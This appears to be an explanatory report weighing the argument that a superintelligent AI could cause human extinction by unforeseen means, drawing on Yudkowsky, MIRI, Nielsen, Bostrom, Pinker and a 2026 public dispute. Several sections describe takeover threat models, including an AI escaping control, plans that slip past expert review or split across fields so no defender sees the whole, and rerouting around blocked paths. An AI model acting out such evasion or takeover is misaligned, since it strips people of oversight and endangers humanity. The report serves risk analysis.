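# Could AI become dangerously capable in every domain at once? The arguments for and against a general superintelligence threat

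## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Some AI researchers believe that a machine better than people at every kind of thinking could kill much or all of humanity by a method nobody has thought of yet. This claim, the general superintelligence threat, differs from more familiar warnings about AI, which name a specific danger such as a cyberattack or a new biological weapon. Those who hold it expect any list of dangers to be incomplete, because the machine would understand things that the people writing the list do not. Some critics doubt that any machine will ever be that good at everything. Others accept that one might be, but deny that its intelligence would give it the power to destroy humanity. Still others object that a threat cannot be assessed if no method is stated.

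Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for decades, mostly among themselves, about whether AI could become dangerously capable in every domain at once. In September 2026 the argument reached the evening news in the United States, after a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Much of what people said in the following weeks mixed up different claims, so this section starts by defining the terms.

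### Superintelligence, generality and power

The mathematician I. J. Good gave an early statement of the idea in a 1965 article, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set a slightly looser standard in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defining a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. In this report, a superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains, a definition that combines Bostrom's "virtually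 all" with Good's comparison to the cleverest people.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the level just below superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and contrasts it with narrow AI, which works only within specific domains. The paper says a superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. Even AGI is an imprecise term. A few writers cited in the paper think it has already arrived, while many others expect it within a decade.

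Generality is the number of different domains in which a system performs well, which is separate from how well it performs in any one of them. A chess engine beats every human player but can do nothing else. A 2023 chatbot could discuss law, cooking and medieval history, but a specialist in any of those could outdo it. AI systems tend to have an uneven capability profile, often called jaggedness, with superhuman performance on some tasks and weak performance on others.

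Power in the world is another separate concept, and a machine can have a lot of it with almost no intelligence. Rendall and colleagues mention the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons. The system was powerful because people had connected it to missiles, not because it was intelligent.

Coxon's warning combines three different claims. According to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (September 2026), Coxon expects that AI that outdoes people will soon be able to break into any computer system, "revolutionize any field overnight", and gain power and resources of its own. The first claim is about skill in one domain, the second is about every domain, and the third is about power. Someone could believe the claim about hacking and doubt the other two.

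### Catastrophic and existential harm

A catastrophic harm, as defined here, kills a great many people or wrecks the institutions they depend on, but leaves survivors who can rebuild. An existential harm is one from which humanity never recovers. It can be extinction or permanent disempowerment, in which people live on but lose all say over their future. The argument about unforeseen methods concerns mass harm, so it includes both. Surveys of researchers usually cover only existential harm.

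Severity is also distinct from likelihood, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, argues early on. People tend to dismiss improbable events as unrealistic, yet an improbable event can be as worrying as a probable one if it is bad enough. In terms of expected deaths, a 1% chance of losing eight billion people equals the certain loss of 80 million. That calculation requires a probability, however, and one of the main disputes is whether anyone can supply one for a danger with no stated method.

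### The four premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. AI can come to exceed humans in every domain that matters.
2. The world offers routes to mass harm that humans have not found.
3. Such an AI could find one of those routes and carry it out.
4. It would do so, through its own goals or a user's.

Premise 1 is limited to "every domain that matters" because an AI that wrote bad poetry could still be dangerous, so a critic cannot refute the premise by finding one thing that machines do poorly. But the domains that matter are those an AI would use to cause mass harm, and under premise 2 nobody knows what the routes to mass harm are. Defenders of the argument therefore rely heavily on generality, because if the machine is better at practically everything, they don't need to guess which skills it would use.

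Premise 2 concerns the world and has nothing to do with AI. Either such routes exist or they do not, whatever anybody builds.

Premise 3 combines two abilities, finding a route and carrying it out, and an AI may have one without the other. Finding a route takes thought, but carrying it out could also take materials, money, time and the cooperation of people who might notice. Defenders reply that they can be confident of the outcome without knowing how the AI would achieve it, just as a novice can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing how. This is called Vingean uncertainty.

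This report examines premises 1 to 3. Premise 4 belongs largely to the study of alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The report assumes premise 4 only for the sake of argument, and asks whether an AI could cause mass harm by a means nobody foresaw if it or its user wanted to.

One reason to separate the premises is arithmetic. The chance that the whole chain holds is the product of four numbers, each of them conditional on the premises before it:

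P(all four) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1, 2 and 3)

Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives premises 1 and 2 a chance of 80% each, premise 3 a chance of 50% and premise 4 a chance of 20%. The product is 6.4%. Someone else could reach the same figure by being almost certain of everything except premise 1, even though the two people disagree about most of the premises.

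### Who accepts which premise

Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written on AI risk since the early 2000s, accept premises 1 to 3 and think premise 4 is likely to come true unless someone works out how to prevent it. Rendall and colleagues hold a similar view. They warn that humanity could lose control of its future to agents far more intelligent than people, which could threaten human survival.

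The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects premise 1. The philosopher David Thorstad makes a narrower objection, disputing the intelligence explosion. If correct, his objection would rule out one fast way of reaching superintelligence but leave slower ones open.

Critics object to the method behind Premise 2 more often than they deny the premise outright. It is hard to show that no undiscovered danger exists, but it is also hard to use the bare claim that one might. Some critics consider this second difficulty the whole problem with the argument.

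Most objections are to premise 3, particularly its claim about carrying out plans. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan distinguish intelligence from power and doubt that intelligence readily turns into power. Some analysts fear that a superintelligence could strip a country of its nuclear deterrent, for instance by locating its submarines. The political scientist James Fearon, as Rendall and colleagues report, thinks countermeasures could thwart such attempts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Rendall and colleagues also cite sceptics who point out that even the most brilliant idea still has to go through procurement and production. These sceptics were responding to forecasts of runaway economic growth, but their point also applies to destructive projects, at least those that need much building.

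### What AI researchers say when asked

The research group AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at the top AI conferences four times since 2016. In the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, one question was how probable it was that future progress in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered this version of the question. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded.

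AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the next survey, from 2024. According to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), over half of the 1,580 researchers thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 72% said that safety research deserved higher priority. Alexander, a blogger and an advocate in this dispute, guesses that the numbers would be higher today. At least one wording of the question had already produced a majority in 2023, so the 2024 majority does not by itself show that researchers had grown more worried.

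Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the 2023 question and relayed critics' complaint that speculation about the far future draws attention from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. The respondents' expertise is also open to doubt. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey, found that many AI experts highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. Knowing how to train a model does not obviously qualify someone to judge what a superintelligence could do with a laboratory or a bank account. Still, it would be odd to ignore the respondents. They are not a fringe group, and Alexander notes that most are academics with no company affiliation.

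Who is asked can matter more than any of this. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question, the mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' average. The organisers had added a qualification to the wording and offered ranges instead of a blank space, but their audience had also chosen to attend an event on existential risk.

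The surveys address premise 1 more directly. Rendall and colleagues report that the 2023 respondents put a 50% chance on AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and add that estimated arrival dates for AGI have become much earlier in recent years. No comparable estimates exist for premises 2 and 3. The extinction question covers every way AI might end or disempower humanity, including ways people have already described, so a researcher could answer "20%" without considering undiscovered methods.

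### The dispute of September 2026

Coxon announced the resignation on September 8, at age 27, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects the replies, many of them from people still employed at the leading companies. It also recounts a CNN interview in which Coxon said that present models were less frightening than the prospect of AI making itself more intelligent, which Good called an intelligence explosion.

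The most widely read reply came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger agreed that AI could kill all humans and wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. The figure looks similar to the survey result but is much more alarming, because it covers only everyone dying within ten years, while the survey question also includes disempowerment and sets no time limit. It is one person's judgement, posted on social media without a derivation, and the reason Hubinger gave, the lack of a plan, bears on premise 4.

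Other estimates from the same weeks range widely. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction was reasonable. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a long-standing safety researcher, gave no number but saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is not worried. Because such well-informed people disagree this much, their numbers are better read as signs of how worried they are than as measurements.

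Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slowdown across the leading companies. President Trump rejected the calls for greater oversight. He said some regulation was needed, without giving specifics, and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). The Pentagon also rejected the extinction warning, according to Constantin's *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026). In November, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reported that more than half of the researchers questioned in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. People can want a slowdown for many reasons, so this figure does not show which premises the respondents accept.

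A lot of the commentary was about motive. Cynics thought the warnings were marketing, or an attempt to get regulators to shut out smaller competitors. Alexander replies persuasively that researchers outside the companies are just as concerned, and that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed. But the people giving the warnings could be sincere and still be wrong about premise 3.

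Franzen (2026), a technology journalist, addresses the argument itself in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* and gives two reasons for calm. The first is that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence. The second is that if an AI did attack, people would have many tools to fight back with, including other AIs of comparable power. The first reason is about the AI's own goals, so it addresses only half of premise 4. The other half is people sending AI on destructive missions, which Franzen thinks is a much greater danger. The second reason addresses premise 3, and it works only if the defenders' AIs can recognise and stop an attack whose method nobody has described.

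## The case that a general AI would find routes to mass harm nobody foresaw

Yudkowsky's version of the argument begins with chess. His *Logical game* uses the name "logical chess" for the closed system that most people think of as chess, and imagines it as a universe containing only a board and two players, where the rules of chess are the laws of physics. Real chess happens in a room, where a player who badly wants to win can bribe the opponent, or rearrange the pieces while the opponent looks away. The list of tricks in *Almost all real-world domains are rich*, from Arbital, a website that hosted much of Yudkowsky's writing on AI, also includes annoying the opponent, paying off the referees and tampering with the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. Any of these might win the game, though none is a chess move. Nobody could ever finish the list, because a real chess match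 is connected to everything else in the world.

Yudkowsky calls a setting like this a rich domain, meaning that it has too many possible strategies for us to search and no known rule that firmly limits what can be achieved. Tic-tac-toe on paper is not rich, since a child can learn every line of play. Chess, treated purely as a logical game, has far more possible games than anyone could search, but its rules still set firm limits that exclude, for example, bribing a referee. According to Arbital, almost all real-world problems are rich, or might be for all anyone knows.

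"Almost all" and "might be" are vague, so Arbital offers a working version. Under this version, people should give at least a one-in-three chance that any superintelligence has options beyond what they can foresee, unless it can only report whether a mathematical statement follows from the standard axioms. No calculation supports the one-in-three figure, so it works better as a rule of caution than as an estimate.

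### Solutions that nobody would recognise

An agent is cognitively uncontainable when people cannot foresee all the strategies available to it. This is usually because the agent is smarter than they are. Anyone who could predict a champion chess program's every move, for example, could play as well as the program. But Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* also covers programs that are less capable than people and still surprise them, because they search through possibilities that people handle badly. Many anecdotes about algorithms behaving oddly fit that description, so a strange solution from an AI is, on its own, weak evidence that the AI is smarter than its makers.

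In a stronger form of the argument, people would not recognise a winning strategy even if someone showed it to them. Arbital's example is an air conditioner. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house could understand the idea of running cold river water over its surfaces, even if they had not thought of it themselves. But if someone gave them the design for an air conditioner, without a demonstration or explanation, they could not tell that it would work, because it depends on facts about gases and heat that nobody knew at the time. Studying the design for longer or asking the cleverest person in the kingdom would not help.

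If that comparison is right, having experts review an AI's plans before anyone acts on them looks like a much weaker safeguard. Experts could read every line of a plan and see nothing wrong if it relied on facts they didn't know.

An eleventh-century reader who understood the drawing of the air conditioner still could not have built one, because nobody could make the compressor or supply the electricity. The example illustrates how people can fail to recognise a solution, but it doesn't help us judge how fast anyone, however clever, could put one into practice.

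### Why the argument needs a generalist

A bee can build a hive and a beaver can build a dam, but neither can look at the other's work and design a stronger dam with a honeycomb structure. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* uses this comparison to distinguish narrow AI from the kind that worries Yudkowsky. A general agent can start with the outcome it wants and reason backwards through a chain of requirements, each of which can belong to a different field.

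Twenty fields can be combined into 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Hardly any expert has mastered three distant fields, so people have explored few of these combinations in depth. An AI that had mastered all twenty would not be limited in this way.

Each field tends to have its own defences. Banks look for fraud, health agencies look for outbreaks, and computer security teams look for intruders. A plan that spanned all three areas could look harmless to each group, because each would see only part of it. Blocking a single route may not help much either. Yudkowsky expects a capable agent whose preferred route is blocked to take the nearest one still open.

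An AI that was superhuman at chemistry but understood nothing else would be dangerous in ways that chemists could at least begin to list. No single profession could do the same for an AI that was superhuman in every field, because some of the dangers might come from combining fields. Most combinations are presumably harmless, though, and we can't learn how many are dangerous by counting them all.

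### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's version

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that now campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence. Its 2025 statement, *The Problem*, applies the reasoning about rich domains to a conflict between humanity and a hostile AI. MIRI argues that real life offers far more options than a chessboard, and that people could anticipate a hundred new kinds of attack and "still not have scratched the surface".

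MIRI asks readers to picture AI as, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock and think ten thousand times faster than ordinary people, doing about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that technology would not advance at the same rate, because tests and experiments take time, but expects such minds to find ways to need fewer of them. It compares AI and humanity to a twenty-first-century army and an eleventh-century one. The modern army wins because of its technology, much of which its opponents could not have imagined or prepared for.

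MIRI adds that a superintelligence could prepare many approaches at the same time, and that only one would need to succeed. The mathematics behind this is simple. If an attacker has *n* independent approaches and each has a probability *p* of working, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Twenty independent approaches with a 5% chance each would give the attacker a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. But if all twenty need the same scarce material, or if the discovery of one would lead people to shut the AI down, they could all fail together, and the true figure could be much closer to 5%. An agent that can attack in many ways does have an advantage, but nobody can work out its size without knowing what the approaches have in common, and the argument assumes that nobody has foreseen them.

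MIRI also argues that not knowing what a superintelligence would do is no reason to relax, because it doesn't make good and bad outcomes equally likely. A lottery ticket will either win or lose, but the odds aren't even. The comparison is fair, but MIRI expects a losing ticket because it thinks most goals an AI might have would be bad for people. That reason bears on what the AI would want (premise 4), not on whether the world contains an undiscovered way for the AI to get it. MIRI's leaders are nevertheless confident about the whole argument, and put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not step in.

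Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the same case to a wider public in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They hold that if people build superhuman AI, they will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). The sixth chapter, "We'd Lose", answers objections listed in the book's online *Resources for Chapter 6*, including that even a superintelligence must obey the laws of physics and that it might need a long time to develop decisive technology.

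The book also contains a fictional account of how AI might kill everyone. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* notes that Yudkowsky and Soares stress they are not predicting that particular story. This follows from their position, since a method they could work out themselves would not take a superintelligence to find. But readers may still judge the argument by the story, rejecting it if they find the story implausible or accepting it if they find the story gripping.

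### Nielsen's version: the danger is the knowledge

The physicist Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that the basic danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the power it would confer, whether people or runaway machines end up using it. He thinks the usual focus on a hostile machine is a mistake. He reasons that any deep understanding of nature is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge serves both good and bad ends. Quantum mechanics helped to produce semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but also nuclear weapons, and physicists had no way of learning only the parts with good uses.

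Nielsen argues that even a perfectly obedient machine could satisfy premise 4 if someone is willing to misuse what it discovers. He does not expect safeguards to prevent this for long. One company may train its system to refuse dangerous requests, but armed forces, rival governments and open-source developers will disagree about what a system should refuse, and some will want no limits.

In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) compares the problem to fire. Societies limit fire damage by making the surroundings safer, with better materials, building codes, alarms and fire brigades, rather than by designing a match that can't burn down a house. In the United States, these measures cost more than $300 billion a year as of 2014. Nielsen thinks the world would need similar measures against whatever dangers AI uncovers, and that they would come slowly because institutions change more slowly than technology.

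In this account a rogue AI is one special case of a wider danger, so someone who finds machine rebellion far-fetched can still accept nearly all of the argument. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises a similar worry. It argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, and lists new weapons of mass destruction among the resulting challenges.

Sceptics can reply that humanity usually deals with dangerous inventions as they appear, which Nielsen calls their best response. When chemicals began to destroy the ozone layer, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. For every failure like leaded petrol, there are thousands of inventions whose early problems people fixed. Nielsen accepts this record but points out that it comes from a period when dangers arrived slowly enough for institutions to respond. If a superintelligence produced them much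 faster, the same institutions might not cope. His argument therefore depends heavily on how fast dangers arrive, as well as on what there is to discover.

### Does a recipe for ruin exist, and could an AI find it?

*Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen 2023) calls the worst thing that such research might turn up a "recipe for ruin": a technology so cheap and easy that almost anyone could use it, and so destructive that it could end humanity or kill, say, more than 90% of people. To think about it clearly, Nielsen first leaves AI out and imagines asking an all-knowing oracle whether a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month to spare could build a device that would destroy the world, without arousing suspicion. The answer depends on the laws of physics and on the technology that people already have.

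Whether an AI could discover such a recipe is a separate question from whether one exists. A recipe could exist even if no machine ever found it, so the common objection that no machine will have godlike powers is a reasonable doubt only about discovery. Nielsen regards discovery as far from certain. Human knowledge is probably very far from complete, and a superintelligence might speed up science enormously without finding any recipes for ruin. A shortage of ideas, resources or experimental data could hold it back. He suspects that recipes do exist and that a superintelligence could find them in the near future, but he presents this as an intuition.

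Nielsen sets out four things that people might hope for:

1. No recipe for ruin exists.
2. If one exists, AI cannot develop it.
3. If AI can develop it, safeguards stop people from learning it.
4. If people do learn it, nobody is both willing and able to use it.

He strongly doubts all of them. But humanity needs only one of these hopes to come true, so a person can doubt each of them and still expect to survive. Suppose someone gives each hope a 40% chance, assuming the ones before it have failed. The chance that all four fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13%. If each hope had only a 20% chance, the result would be about 41%. Both figures are alarming, but neither makes ruin the most likely outcome. Nielsen does not offer his own figure. He thinks talk of a "probability of doom" misleads people because it treats the risk as fixed, when it depends on what they choose to do.

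Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers whether undiscovered routes to mass harm exist. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than care. Nuclear weapons turned out to need materials that are very hard to produce, which no physicist in 1930 could have guaranteed. If people could have made them from common household items, Bostrom argues, cities would have become uninhabitable and civilisation might well have collapsed.

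Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological progress will at some point give people capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, countries have no dependable way of solving global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

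This hypothesis is easier to satisfy than the claim that a recipe for ruin exists, though Nielsen sometimes treats the two as the same. For Bostrom, killing 15% of humanity is enough, while Nielsen has in mind 90% or more. Bostrom also counts technologies that no teenager could use, such as a weapon that gives an advantage to whichever government strikes first, or a profitable industrial process with ruinous side effects. So the world could be vulnerable in Bostrom's sense without containing a recipe for ruin. The hypothesis also sets no date, so a black ball that takes another thousand years to reach would make it true but would be of little use to an AI built this century.

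Bostrom is also more cautious than many who cite him. He calls the truth of the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, but says it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He thinks better policing and global governance might protect a vulnerable world, though they would considerably reduce privacy and national independence.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls the opposing view the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if governance doesn't improve. Many positions lie between the two, and by 2026 Nielsen preferred to ask how vulnerable the world is. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not have wiped out humanity. By 1960 they plausibly could, though maintaining the threat took a sizeable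 share of the world's resources. Nielsen thinks advances in biological engineering have since put world-changing destruction within reach of smaller groups at much lower cost. If so, the world has become more vulnerable over time, and knowing that is more informative than knowing that some black ball might exist.

### What experts have missed before

The main historical example in Nielsen (2026) is Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific in 1954. Its designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons, but it reached 15. The fallout killed a disputed number of people and exposed more than a thousand others to serious radiation. Nielsen describes this as a failure by outstanding scientists to anticipate a deadly possibility "latent in nature", and asks what others may remain undiscovered.

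Castle Bravo is good evidence that experts can be badly wrong about the limits of their own technology, but weaker evidence for undiscovered routes to mass harm. The designers knew they were building an enormously destructive weapon, and they underestimated its yield by a factor of two and a half. The mistake didn't reveal a new kind of danger or put civilisation at risk.

Nielsen also gives a counterexample. In 1946 physicists investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere and end almost all life on Earth, and correctly concluded that it could not. The question was precise, and existing theory was good enough to answer it. The real world may be a rich domain, but science can sometimes set firm limits within it. However, the physicists could rule out this catastrophe only because somebody had thought of it first.

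The atomic bomb is the stronger precedent. Bostrom recounts that in 1933 Ernest Rutherford, one of the founders of nuclear physics, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Twelve years later, atomic bombs destroyed two cities. Even while the bomb was being developed, Admiral William Leahy, a senior military adviser to President Truman who had taught physics and chemistry, declared that it would never go off. A list of threats to humanity drawn up in 1900 could not have included nuclear war, because the relevant physics had not been discovered. So at least once, greater understanding of nature has revealed a route to mass harm that nobody had foreseen. But building the bomb took a vast industrial effort, which makes it a poor example of a recipe for ruin.

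### From unknown options to a catastrophic one

If the world is a rich domain, it contains options nobody has thought of, but it doesn't follow that any of them is catastrophic. Cooking is also a rich domain, and a superintelligent chef would invent dishes that astonish us, but we don't conclude that one of them could end civilisation. The inference from unforeseen options to catastrophic ones is the weakest step in Yudkowsky's version of the argument, and the chess example tends to obscure it. Everyone already knows that a person can win a chess match, so the only question is how. But people dispute whether humanity could be destroyed at all by some unsuspected means requiring few resources.

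Real-world domains are rich because things in them are connected, but those connections also don't settle whether an AI would find unforeseen routes to mass harm. Two things can be connected without giving anyone a practical way to control one through the other. A pebble thrown on Earth exerts a tiny gravitational pull on the Moon, but even Arbital grants that no AI could use pebbles to control the Moon.

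The meaning of "rich" also shifts. In its basic sense, a rich domain is one that people can neither search completely nor put firm limits on, so the term describes human ignorance. Arbital, in explaining why a smarter agent would do better, adds the condition that more thinking must lead to better solutions. Some problems don't meet this condition. If only one solution is good and failed attempts give no hint of where to find it, a superintelligence might do no better than a person. Mass harm could be rich in the first sense but not the second.

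Defenders of the argument can reasonably reply that people already know of kinds of mass harm, including nuclear war and pandemics, so nobody needs to prove that catastrophe is physically possible. It is uncertain whether cheaper, faster or less detectable routes exist, but scientists have uncovered so many dangerous possibilities in the past century that it would be surprising if they had already found them all. Nielsen adds that moderately worrying discoveries can sometimes combine into something much worse. This argument is better than the one from richness alone because it relies on a record of actual discoveries.

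An easy way to destroy the world could exist even though nobody has triggered it by accident, which some people take as a sign that there isn't one. As Nielsen points out, only a minute fraction of the ways in which matter can be arranged have come about by chance, while someone who understands what they are looking for can go almost straight to it. He imagines a planet where fire is unknown and seems impossible, but where one deliberate spark would set most of the surface alight. Its inhabitants could live safely for ages and take their survival as proof that no such danger existed, until their science improved. The story is coherent, so long survival cannot rule out a recipe for ruin, but it gives no reason to think that Earth is such a planet.

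Defenders also have undiscovered options, and a superintelligence working for humanity might find protective measures as unexpected as any attack. Nielsen replies that attack and defense need not be evenly matched, and that some simple weapons are very hard to defend against. He is right that a balance isn't guaranteed, but attackers won't necessarily have the advantage in every case.

The history and the thought experiments together justify Bostrom's position that nobody should be confident the world is safe. They do not justify Nielsen's stronger claim that the discovery of recipes for ruin is "very likely", which he acknowledges rests on intuitions that others do not share. Doubt about whether such recipes exist limits how much an AI's intelligence can add to the case. A person who gives a 10% chance to the existence of a recipe for ruin cannot consistently give more than 10% to an AI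 finding one, however intelligent the AI. This limit is not entirely firm, because Nielsen points out that whether a recipe exists depends on the state of the world as well as on the laws of physics. An AI that transformed the technology in people's homes and workplaces might make something cheap and easy that had been impossible the year before.

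## The case that no AI will be superhuman at everything

Yudkowsky and MIRI's argument depends on a machine that is better than people at practically everything, because only such a machine could combine fields in ways nobody can list. The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that anyone will ever build one. He sees intelligence as a collection of mechanisms, each of which solves some problems but not others. He thinks people who fear superintelligence picture intelligence as a quantity: mice have a little, humans have more, and a future machine could have almost any amount.

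### Pinker's argument

Pinker sets out this view in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), an exchange on computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. He defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. For example, a basketball strategy that is intelligent for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, and one that is smart under professional rules can be foolish under college rules. He concludes that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, and that engineers will build "better and better gadgets" rather than one all-purpose mind.

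Pinker adds that any intelligent system can know only what observation and experiment reveal, so even a brilliant machine would have to wait for telescopes, laboratories and clinical trials to supply the facts. But people have to wait for them too, and a machine could still make better use of the evidence than the best human scientists do, which is all that premise 1 requires. When Pinker describes superintelligence as "perfect omniscience", he means something far more capable than Bostrom's definition requires. The wait for experiments is a more serious problem for premise 3, since it could slow an AI that was trying to carry out a plan.

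Aaronson replied with a thought experiment in which a computer simulates Einstein's brain at a thousand times its natural speed. Given the physics of 1904, the simulation would discover special relativity within hours, and in a year it would do a thousand years of thinking. If sped-up versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and others joined it, and each could work with thousands of copies of themselves, they would soon be the leading intellectual force on Earth. Aaronson did not expect anyone to build AI this way. He wanted a clear example of something almost everybody would call superintelligent, so that whether it was possible would become a question for engineers rather than philosophers.

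Pinker answered that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". In politics, for instance, Einstein thought that only a world government could save humanity, and a sped-up simulation of him would have reached the same impractical conclusion sooner. Pinker also argued that speed helps little when the number of possibilities grows exponentially. If a theory consists of *n* yes-or-no choices, there are 2ⁿ candidate theories. Since 1,000 is about 2¹⁰, a thousandfold increase in speed would let a blind search handle only ten more choices. Aaronson objected that Einstein did not search blindly, and that the simulation would have Einstein's talent for shortcuts before anyone sped it up.

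Aaronson is right about the search, but the point about politics still holds. A sped-up Einstein would still be better in some fields than in others. Adding von Neumann and Austen helps, because a team of geniuses can cover every field in which some human has excelled. But the team would be superhuman more in speed and numbers than in depth of insight.

### The general factor

Pinker's position looks odd at first because he has long defended IQ tests. People who do well on vocabulary tests also tend to do well at remembering strings of digits and answering factual questions. Psychologists summarise these correlations with a general factor called *g*. If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.3, a single dimension accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.3) / 10, or 37%, of the variation in scores.

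The writer Sarah Constantin asked why *g* should not extend well beyond the human range. Pinker answers her in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, a second exchange with Aaronson. He accepts that *g* is useful for comparing people but thinks it is irrelevant to AI, because it describes differences within a narrow range and does not explain how minds work. He compares it to the overall score in the pentathlon. Good swimmers may also tend to be good fencers and shooters, but nobody could design a superathlete by extrapolating the total. Pinker also points out that simple programs have far outperformed people on some parts of IQ tests since the 1970s, but this did not help them drive cars or cure cancer.

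The old programs are good evidence that a test can measure a broad ability in people and a very narrow one in machines, but they do not show that every machine will be narrow.

Aaronson pressed Pinker on whether superintelligence was impossible or merely hard to define. He argued that it would be surprising if the human brain were close to the physical limit, because evolution had to fit it through the birth canal and run it on little energy, and had no reason to prepare it for advanced mathematics. Pinker replied that possible things often never get built. People in the 1960s predicted nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners, he said, but nobody has made one because it would be very difficult and the benefit is doubtful. Aaronson imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic asking why anyone would combine letters, music, books, calendars and difficult sums in a single device. He said the sceptic would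 have been right about how much work it would take but wrong to think the device made no sense.

### The letters of 2026

The dispute revived on September 20, 2026, when Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), because he thought formal debates reward put-downs and do little to establish the truth. He apologised for any offence but stood by his view that most stories of AI doom are preposterous, and gave four arguments against them. The one that bears on premise 1 is his argument from 2022 that any intelligent system is a mechanism suited to some problems and not others.

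In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6. At some point, he argues, a model will be more intelligent than people. He says he needs no deeper theory of intelligence than that.

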